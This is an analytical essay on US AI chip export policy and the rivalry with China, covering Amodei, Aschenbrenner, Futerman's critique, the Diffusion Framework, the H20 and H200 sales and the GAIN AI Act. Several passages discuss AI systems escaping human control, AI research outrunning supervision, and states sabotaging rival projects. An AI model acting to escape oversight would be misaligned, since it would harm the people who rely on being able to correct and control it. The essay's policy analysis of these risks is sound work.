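When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, and many people concluded that Chinese companies no longer needed many advanced chips. Amodei concluded the opposite. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling by a factor of about four each year. He considered DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, the more important advance, but it was weaker than the leading American models, at a level of ability that took perhaps half as much spending to reach. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much as an American model from the year before (4 × 2 = 8).

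He added that AI companies spend such savings on better models. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with $100 million can do training that used to cost $200 million. A competitor with $1 billion can use the same method to do training that used to cost $2 billion, so it can still do ten times as much. On this reasoning, efficiency makes each chip more valuable and export controls more important.

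He also did not think DeepSeek's hardware proved the controls useless. The company reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. Some were H20s, which he wanted banned too. Others were H800s, probably shipped before the 2023 revision, and any H100s must have been smuggled. He argued that a $1 billion trade can be hidden, but that hiding a $100 billion trade would be much harder. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

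Aschenbrenner praised the 2022 controls but thought China could probably get around the chip shortage. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make 7 nm chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's equivalent cost only two to three times as much for the same performance. He calculated that manufacturing accounts for less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12 per cent of a data centre's cost, and tripling it would add no more than about 24 per cent. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

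He feared theft more. American laboratories had the best methods, but he thought their security was so poor that China could steal them, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. He wanted the laboratories locked down at once.

Anthropic's 2026 paper gives some support to both. It cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, so Aschenbrenner seems to have underestimated China's shortage of chips. But Anthropic puts the American lead in models at "at least several months". It blames the small size of that lead on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres in South-East Asia, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. America's large advantage in chips had not produced a comparable advantage in models, partly because ideas and outputs were leaking much as Aschenbrenner had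 feared, and Anthropic argues for stopping the leaks.

### What they would offer China

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, the institute that Jason Matheny ran. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

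Aschenbrenner thought it "fanciful" to hope for an early safety treaty, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead could be decisive, and would be tempted to cheat. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

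Aschenbrenner's language is more warlike than Amodei's, but his terms are in one way easier for Beijing to accept, because he would leave the Communist Party in power. Amodei's essay does not promise that, and he hoped that democracies with superior AI could send information past the censors and help dissidents. The Decoder reports that in a later essay he urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who expected that to follow defeat would have good reason to keep competing. Amodei did write that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI, and that chip controls were meant to prevent military dominance. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but says the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

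Some critics attacked the assumption that democracies can be trusted with the advantage. Current Affairs, discussing a later Amodei essay that repeated the entente proposal, called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objected to giving the American military such power under its current president. 404 Media argued that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices. Neither objection settles what the United States should do about chips if the Chinese government intends to compete regardless. The next argument, which does address that question, is about whether talk of competition makes the competition worse.

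### Threats to humanity and the rivalry of states

In 2009 Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver extended securitization theory to threats against something larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a religion, a political system or the human race. They called this macrosecuritization. During the Cold War, both superpowers claimed to defend a whole way of life, and their allies' smaller quarrels came to be treated as parts of that struggle.

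The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the idea to human-made dangers that could destroy civilisation. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind chiefly through mutual restraint and resilience. In his 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states so often fail to act on such dangers. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns that humanity is in danger and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce or remove the danger.

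Sears examined ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. Biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter and nuclear proliferation were at least partial successes. He concluded that success depends on the great powers agreeing that humanity's survival is threatened and that this threat takes priority over their other concerns. In each failure, a narrative about national survival had prevailed over one about human survival.

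Atomic energy is the case closest to AI. After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the bomb argued that only international control could prevent a catastrophe. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and would not stop trying to build a bomb until they did. Talks broke down within about a year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to Sears, each government had come to see losing an arms race as a more pressing danger than the race itself.

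### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In mid-2024 Gideon Futerman, writing as a member of the AI safety community, drew on this history to criticize *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and 6 of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", he found that three referred to a race with China and only one unambiguously to AI endangering humanity. Aschenbrenner did speak of protecting the whole free world, but Futerman thought that in practice this would look just like protecting America.

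The word counts are weak evidence on their own. Aschenbrenner wrote repeatedly about self-destruction, and he wanted a lead partly to avoid it. Futerman's more important claim, like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's in 2018, was that talk of a race can start one, whether or not a rival is close behind. As precedents, he cited the Manhattan Project, which continued after Nazi Germany's bomb programme had failed, and American officials' Cold War fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

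Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to gain a lead by treating AI as a matter of survival and putting the work under national-security control. To use that lead for safety, the same government must later decide that the rivalry is no longer so urgent. Futerman doubted that officials could reverse themselves at that point, and thought they would already have pushed aside the people asking them to, as earlier officials had done to the atomic scientists.

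Futerman also argued that the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner described could provoke an attack. If superintelligence could disable nuclear weapons, a nuclear power that saw its rival close to building it would have a strong reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". Futerman thought this gave both governments a reason to agree not to build it. Neither had the technology yet, so neither would have to give up a weapon it already had, as the Baruch plan had required of the Americans. The projects would need enormous buildings and a great deal of power, so each side might be able to monitor the other.

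Futerman also suggested that superintelligence might be so expensive that only a government alarmed about national security would pay for it, in which case not raising the alarm would buy time. This claim has held up less well. Amodei expected several American companies to buy the millions of chips themselves, and by 2026 Anthropic was describing the "colossal capital advantage" that American laboratories had from their revenues and investors.

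Futerman accepted better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights, which Aschenbrenner also wanted, but thought governments could introduce them through ordinary regulation.

### What readers answered

Readers of Futerman's post were divided. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had been wrong to present his conclusion as inevitable, but thought the opposite conclusion was not inevitable either. After many hours on the question, this reader still thought, with great uncertainty, that Aschenbrenner's course was more likely to be right. *Situational Awareness* had convinced another reader of the national-security approach, and this reader felt "a little chastened" by Futerman's reply but thought it missed an important disagreement. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could solve alignment within months if they had a sufficient lead, and many people in AI safety did not.

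A third reader thought Futerman relied too heavily on Sears's authority and had not explained why great powers would put humanity first on AI. Futerman had also written that national framing was dangerous "definitionally", because it led to macrosecuritization failure. The reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman agreed that he had worded this badly, and said he could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization failed but governments still acted effectively.

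The same reader gave a political reason for moving towards Aschenbrenner's side. The reader thought that sensible action faced too much opposition, and that Donald Trump looked likely to lead the Republicans alongside JD Vance, who seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. People who worked in national security might have more influence with that party. The reader wanted outreach to them and not a government project to build superintelligence, but expected the outreach to lead "more or less inevitably" to such a project. Futerman answered that national securitization had such a poor record that pessimism about the alternatives did not justify it, and that Republicans also cared about things other than national security.

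The participants in this exchange discussed tactics more openly than the published chip proposals of 2023 and 2024 did. One recommended addressing a national-security audience because of who might win an election, and accepted a risk that others considered catastrophic. This was a single comment that did not mention chip controls, so it cannot show why any organisation in Washington chose its arguments. In another discussion of *Situational Awareness*, someone who had been around the community for about a decade said that in 2016 a piece like it would have counted as a serious breach of norms, and that its author might have lost speaking invitations. That claim cannot be checked, but the comment suggests that some members had noticed the change and disliked it.

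### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner was right that a close race leaves little room for caution unless both sides agree to slow down, because a country with no lead falls behind if it slows down alone. But a country with a lead might not use the extra time for caution, and the plan has several weaknesses on this point.

One difficulty is that the United States has several competing developers. If the leading American laboratory were two years ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, a six-month delay would give that competitor the lead. Chip controls on China would not prevent this. Aschenbrenner expected a government project to take over the work, which would leave one decision-maker, though one with a military mission. Without such a project, the government would need the power to slow every American company at once, and people worried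 about losing to China tend to resist that kind of domestic rule.

The leader must also know how far ahead it is. Anthropic called its own estimate of the American lead "necessarily uncertain". The missile gap suggests that unsure officials tend to assume the worst about a rival, and if they did, they would not use a lead they actually had.

The Baruch plan is a precedent for the deal that Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China. The United States proposed the plan when it was far ahead, and the Soviet Union refused it and caught up. Aschenbrenner could reply that Soviet leaders knew they could catch up, whereas China would know it could not. But the deal would then depend on Beijing accepting that it had lost, just when it had the most reason to sabotage the United States.

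Anthropic's 2026 paper is the fullest later statement of the case by a company that might be able to slow down. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It calls for extending the lead to between 12 and 24 months, which it says would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But the paper makes no commitment to slow down and doesn't set aside any of the lead for safety. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a country that stopped for six months to test its systems would, other things being equal, see its lead shrink. In September 2026, however, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow its pace.

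### Do Sears's cases show a cause?

Ten cases are few, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and one is AI, whose outcome is still unknown. The definition of failure includes an inadequate response by states, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. The history has to show that national framing caused governments to do too little.

Governments tend to describe a technology in terms of national security, and to refuse limits on it, when it promises a large advantage. The language could therefore be a result of that advantage rather than the cause of the refusal. The cases Sears counts as successes fit this explanation fairly well. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States had decided for its own reasons that it could do without biological weapons. The treaty against nuclear proliferation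 let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, at least for the time being. None of these agreements required a great power to give up something it thought it needed to survive, whereas international control of atomic energy would have.

Nuclear non-proliferation is also hard to interpret because both sides cite it as evidence. Sears counted it as a partial success for the defence of humanity. Aschenbrenner cited it as proof that a leading country must first be strong and then offer others peaceful technology in return for restraint, which he called "the only path that's been shown to work". The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably needed both a widespread fear of nuclear war and two superpowers that wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, so it does not show which approach would work for AI.

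The cases do support a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. None of them shows a great power building a decisive lead in a dangerous technology and then giving up much of it for everyone's safety. His plan requires that to happen at least once, and under more pressure than in 1946.

### Defending a country and humanity together

Some policies serve both aims, such as protecting models from theft, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discussed. Chip controls may also serve both, as long as having fewer developers reduces the chance of disaster.

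An advocate can also present an uncontrolled American system as a danger to Americans. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that, whatever one's ethical preferences, the entente is fundamentally flawed and "against US national security interests". This kind of argument appeals to national security without making China the source of the danger, so unlike Aschenbrenner's version, it could support limits at home.

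The two aims conflict when caution would mean losing the lead. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and its researchers ask for six months to fix a system they do not trust. An official who puts the nation first will probably refuse or look for a shortcut, while one who puts humanity first will want to stop and will need China to stop too. That is hard to arrange when American policymakers have spent years describing China's government as the threat.

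Futerman thought a larger threat could in principle bring the rivalry under control. The Cold War had restrained some regional conflicts by absorbing them, and a shared fear of AI might likewise restrain the competition between Washington and Beijing. For that to happen, both governments would have to fear AI itself, rather than each other as the Cold War blocs did.

Even then, protecting humanity in the name of security would have its own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, asked whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* (2025), a conference paper on the war in Ukraine, warned that the policy would have significant drawbacks and carry its own securitization risk. For AI, it might mean an international body that could inspect any large data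 centre and stop any training run. Such a body could prevent the accident that safety advocates fear, but its members would also decide who could use the technology, and governments that distrust one another would have to agree on its membership.

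## 2025: Both sides of the chip dispute claim national security

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Biden administration extended chip controls to almost the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and which foreign companies could hold copies of the most capable models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described it as perhaps the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. By the end of the year, the Trump administration had dropped the framework and agreed to let China buy a chip with more than three times the processing power at which the 2022 controls took effect. Both administrations said they were protecting national security.

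### Caps for most of the world

Under the framework, exporters needed government authorisation to send advanced chips to any country, but the conditions varied widely. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in the policy database AGORA, sets out three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
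| Close allies | Eighteen places, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No national cap; each buyer signs a one-time certificate | Companies based there may hold them |
| Middle group | Most other countries | Officials presume approval up to a national cap, then refuse | Officials presume refusal |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Officials presume refusal | Officials presume refusal |

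Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted that the middle group included both Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Each country in the group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

- Standard cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s
- Cap for a government that gave Washington security assurances: up to twice as much, or 100,000 H100s

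If a country put all 50,000 chips in one cluster and ran them for ninety days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly fifteen times as many as the cluster of 10,000 A100s in Virginia would perform in the same time. A country in the middle group could therefore have trained a very large model but could not have built many such clusters.

The cap was looser than it looked. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count. Companies that met strict security standards could also apply for their own allowances. These did not count against the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Only companies based in the United States or the eighteen allied places could get an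 allowance valid in many countries. The framework thus steered much of the world's AI computing towards data centres owned by American and allied companies.

The control on model weights was new. It started at 10²⁶ training operations, the same threshold at which Biden's 2023 executive order had required American developers to report their training runs. Luke Muehlhauser had put "software export controls" first on his list of safety ideas in 2023, and this control came close to what he described, although it exempted companies from allied countries. It applied only to models whose developers kept the weights private, and its threshold rose as the best models with published weights improved. If anyone could download a model as good as one trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would start above that level. This suits the aim of denying rivals something they cannot get elsewhere, but it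 would do little to reassure someone who thinks the model itself is dangerous, even when it is public.

The Bureau described the rule's aims in language that fits both rationales. It said the rule was necessary for national security and foreign policy, and was also meant to reduce "the risks posed by the unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. The rule did not restrict American developers at home. The company in Virginia could train any model it liked and needed permission only to send the weights abroad.

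### Anthropic's defence and the slow repeal

The Trump administration began to reconsider the framework before the 15 May deadline for companies to comply. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, asked officials to keep and strengthen the framework. The comment's opening paragraph called it "essential to winning strategic competition with China".

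Anthropic wrote its comment for its new audience. It credited the first Trump administration with founding the policy, and wrote that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and give the first nation to build it a decisive strategic advantage. It also warned that without strong controls the United States could lose AI data centres to other countries, as it had lost solar panel and battery manufacturing. The section on benefits and risks covers adversaries who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not loss of control. Dario Amodei had already given these reasons in public, so the comment did not hide an opposite view. But it left out loss of control, the argument that most distinguishes a safety company from other American companies that want their foreign competitors to have fewer chips.

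The administration was not persuaded, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the framework would have stifled American innovation. Officials also objected to the paperwork and to the damage to relations with other countries. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". He accepted the Biden administration's account of the threat but wanted to restrict far fewer countries.

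The announcement had less legal effect than the Commerce Department claimed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had told its staff not to enforce the framework but had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The framework was still in the regulations in May 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the Bureau rescinded it and the control on model weights in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule closes a gap in the controls on China by mainly targeting foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It drops most of the limits on everyone else.

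### Chips as enriched uranium

While officials were reconsidering the framework, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tried to combine the safety and national-security rationales in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. They argued that AI was best viewed "through a national security lens" and listed three threats: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

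Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued that the United States needed a lead over China so that it could be careful. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought trying for a decisive lead was itself the danger.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. The quickest way to get it may be to let AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it.
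3. Officials who fear losing the race may accept a high risk of losing control. The paper imagines a risk above 10 per cent, and compares this with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.
4. Such a project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the developers keep control, their government can dominate its rivals, and if they lose control, everyone is in danger.
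5. Rival governments therefore have reason to sabotage the project by hacking it, by corrupting its training or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike most security arguments for chip controls, this argument about national survival gives every government, including the American one, a reason not to rush. The paper rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because China would not wait for it to finish.

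The paper discusses chips under a separate heading, nonproliferation. The threat of sabotage can deter a government with data centres to lose, but it may not deter a terrorist group, so the paper proposes keeping powerful AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Its stated goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the material hardest to make, and the paper argues that they could limit the spread of powerful AI by controlling chips.

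Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips with the declared inventory, and cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would check that chips declared obsolete had left service, as they do with old chemical weapons. Software on the chips would add location checks, renewable operating licences and limits on networking, much like designs that CNAS and IAPS had published a year earlier.

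The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then diverts them to China. But elsewhere the authors treat China as a responsible power that shares the United States' interest in keeping chips from terrorists. They hope that if Washington guards its chips like uranium, Beijing will too, and they cite the US programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Someone who wanted to keep China behind would support the inspections in Singapore but would have no reason to welcome a well-guarded stock of advanced chips in Shenzhen.

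The comparison with uranium is weakest for rogue actors, the threat the paper applies it to. The paper cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and infers that chip controls would substantially limit such actors. But terrorists could download a model that somebody else had trained and run it on far fewer chips than training requires. The paper partly concedes this when it suggests that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons might be worse than letting a rival superpower steal them. Chip controls are much better suited to stopping those who want to train a frontier model from scratch, who for the foreseeable future will mostly be states and large companies.

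The paper also proposes lighter rules for American AI companies than its nuclear analogy implies. A private company needs a government licence to enrich uranium, but Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that licensing would suit an industry that changes as fast as AI. They favour mandatory government tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons, and legal liability for developers whose models are misused.

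### The case for selling chips

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, accepted that the United States was in a race with China, but he measured success by whether most of the world ran on American or Chinese chips and models. Nvidia, which would sell many of the American chips, agreed.

1. Developers write software for a particular make of chip, and moving to another make is slow and expensive.
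2. If American companies cannot sell to a country, its developers will learn to use Chinese chips, above all Huawei's.
3. The sales will pay for Huawei to improve its chips, and the developers will improve the software for them.
4. Huawei will then compete with Nvidia in other countries too.
5. The United States should therefore sell widely, and sell China chips good enough to keep its developers from switching, though not the best ones.

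This became official policy for most of the world in July 2025, when Trump signed an order titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order aimed to have American AI adopted worldwide in order to "secure our continued technological dominance". The government would help companies sell foreign customers a complete package of chips, models and applications. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* described the programme as in some ways an alternative to the Biden framework, but one that only promoted exports. It suggested that selling the parts together could keep a country that bought American chips from running Chinese models on them.

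Extending the argument to China was more controversial, but Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn's 2020 brief had already argued for keeping China dependent. It too supported continuing to sell China chips for peaceful use. Sacks and Nvidia could claim that their position was closer to that brief than the 2022 rule was.

Khan and Flynn's argument differs from the market-share argument in two large ways. They wanted dependence as a way to police China's use of the chips, whereas the market-share argument is mainly about keeping customers. They also wanted to withhold the machines that China would need to make substitutes. Selling chips creates lasting dependence only if the customer cannot or does not want to build a substitute, and the Chinese government had been paying for substitutes for years. If China uses American chips until its own are ready, the United States will have helped Chinese AI developers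 without holding back Chinese chipmakers for long.

Supporters of controls have a similar problem with evidence. They expect a chip shortage to slow China's AI development, while their opponents expect it to speed up Huawei's chip development. Both may be right over different periods, so which effect matters more again depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. The security argument for selling chips is therefore most convincing to people who do not share the forecast that led AI safety advocates to care about compute.

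### From the H20 to the H200

The H20, Nvidia's chip for China under the 2023 limits, has a TPP of about 2,400, half the level at which controls normally begin, which made it a poor chip for training large models. But it was good for running them, because its memory is faster than the H100's. Running a model depends heavily on memory speed, since the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights.

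In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. Anthropic welcomed the restriction in its comment that month. In July the administration reversed the decision. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

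Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the change in terms of the race with China. He said that the United States should sell the Chinese enough to get their developers addicted to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in the H20, citing calls by American politicians for location tracking in exported chips. They also discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. IAPS had proposed location verification to make exports safer, but the idea gave Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to avoid depending on American technology.

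On 8 December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but better memory, and more than six times the processing power of the H20. Only Nvidia's newest generation was better, so the H200 was well above the fourth-best chip that Lutnick had described in July. Trump wrote that the conditions on the sales would allow for "continued strong National Security".

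The H20 is a clear example of Ole Wæver's warning that those in power decide what security requires. The same administration restricted the chip and released it within three months, citing national security both times. By taking a share of the revenue, it also made the restriction look like something a company could pay to avoid. Advocates who had argued only that American security required the ban could say Trump was wrong, but he had more authority on that subject than they did. Arguing instead that nobody should send such chips to a laboratory no inspector could enter would at least have given them a standard to hold the government to, since the H200 decision did not open any Chinese laboratory to inspection for loss-of-control risks.

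### The GAIN AI Act

Congress was less willing to trust the president's judgement. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and prominent critic of China, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

The GAIN AI Act's main provision was a right of first refusal. Before selling advanced chips to a buyer in China or another country of concern, an American chipmaker would have to give American customers a chance to buy them. It could export the chips they did not want, but would have to show that it was not offering the foreign buyer a better price. The bill also covered countries that hosted, or planned to host, an adversary's military or intelligence base. It took memory speed into account, so it would have covered Nvidia's H20. It was stricter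 about the most powerful chips. The text quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* stated that the United States should deny export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more.

The bill's supporters included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which describes itself as a nonprofit that advocates for AI policy in the public interest. Gizmodo called it a lobbying group for the AI industry, which is misleading because ARI has often supported rules that AI companies oppose. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later held senior posts at the Pentagon. ARI is only loosely an AI safety group, because it works on everyday harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose policy lead Brian McGrail also defended the bill, is more clearly one.

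Both organisations defended the bill in terms Banks could have used. McGrail called it essentially "America First, for AI". Carson compared advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry. He said that because supply was short, every chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth". He also said the bill would be a major win for competitiveness and national security.

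The main dispute became whether chips were in short supply. Huang had told investors that "everything is sold out", but Nvidia later said that this referred to chips for rent in the cloud, not chips for sale. The company insisted that selling H20s did not reduce its supply of other products. The analyst Paul Triolo thought that waits of several months might be normal for such orders. Gregory Allen of CSIS replied that since 2022 there had been more buyers than chips, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another buyer. McGrail added that the H20 and the better chips used the same components and came from the same factories. The two sides may have been talking about different chips. Selling H20s already in a warehouse took no supply from American buyers, because those H20s could not be turned into other chips, but making new H20s used factory capacity that could have gone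 to better chips.

Carson's argument is odd for a safety advocate. A defender of CSET's early chip proposals had cited as an advantage that they did not directly speed up American AI. Under the GAIN AI Act, chips that did not go to China would go to American companies, and Carson presented the resulting acceleration as the benefit. The safety rationale can still support this if a few American laboratories are easier to supervise than many laboratories in two countries. But then supervision matters at least as much as the chips, and the bill did not provide any. The bill would also have weakened over time. Once Nvidia could make enough chips for everyone, American customers would stop claiming those meant for export, and their right of first refusal would no longer hold back exports.

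The companies that might have benefited were mostly quiet. In October, Transformer found that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal position on the bill, although Amodei openly supported export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of ARI thought they were afraid of offending their supplier, which could "move you to the back of the line". Anthropic may have felt freer to speak because it also used chips from Amazon and Google.

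Sacks urged senators to remove the amendment, arguing that keeping Chinese companies reliant on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. The Senate still passed its version of the NDAA on 9 October with the GAIN AI Act included. The House version had no equivalent. When negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final text in early December, they left the act out, and Trump announced the H200 decision within days. Supporters of chip controls returned with new bills in 2026.

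### The "doomer" charge

Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act is a good test of whether security language protected safety advocates from attacks on their beliefs and motives. Nvidia said that the Diffusion Framework, an earlier rule, had been a self-defeating policy "based on doomer science fiction" and that nobody should revive it. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Gizmodo's report makes clear that the phrase referred to the Diffusion Framework, although some later accounts give the impression that it was about the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia brought up the older rule to discredit the new bill, which it said would create similar restrictions.

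The text of the framework gives the charge only limited support. It regulates exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and does not mention machines taking over. But a worldwide cap on chips is hard to justify solely as a way to keep them from the Chinese army. It makes more sense if one expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years, and people who had worked at CSET had brought that expectation into the White House. One of them, Ben Buchanan, was still advising Biden on AI when the administration issued the framework. Nvidia had therefore identified a real assumption behind the rule, though it gave that assumption an insulting name. The company could ridicule this forecast, which the safety and security arguments shared, without having to show that anyone was hiding a safety agenda.

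Nvidia also questioned the honesty and patriotism of Carson and his allies. It accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan, his administration's national AI strategy, and of surrendering America's chance to lead the world in AI. Carson had also made his whole case in terms of American leadership, so either side could accuse the other of disloyalty.

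The advocates also made accusations. MacKenzie suspected that Nvidia's opposition came entirely from self-interest, and said that its earlier denials of chip smuggling were a reason to take its claims "with a grain of salt". This was a fair point, since Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake. The dispute over whether chip sales endangered the country was therefore partly about whom to trust.

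Security language won the advocates a Republican sponsor with a reputation for toughness on China, and an amendment that passed the Senate against the wishes of the president's adviser. A bill to limit chips because AI might escape human control would probably not have got that far in 2025, but that is a guess because nobody tried one. The "doomer" label probably did not defeat the amendment, since Sacks had also argued against the amendment on strategic grounds, the House had never adopted it, and the president wanted to sell the chips.

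## 2024–2026: How the China argument was used against AI safety rules

Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act had both appealed to American security, the supporters to withhold chips and the opponents to sell them. Companies and officials also cited the rivalry with China to oppose the rules that safety advocates wanted for American AI developers. Some critics hold the advocates partly responsible, arguing that those who made China the reason to act on AI made risk reduction a secondary goal and strengthened people who wanted a confrontation with Beijing.

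The charge is fair only if the advocates' arguments made a difference. Technology companies had their own reasons to talk about China and had started doing so early.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

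The argument was much older than the bill. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds that since the mid-2010s mainly people with industry motives have invoked an arms race with China, and that they have done so to resist regulation. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

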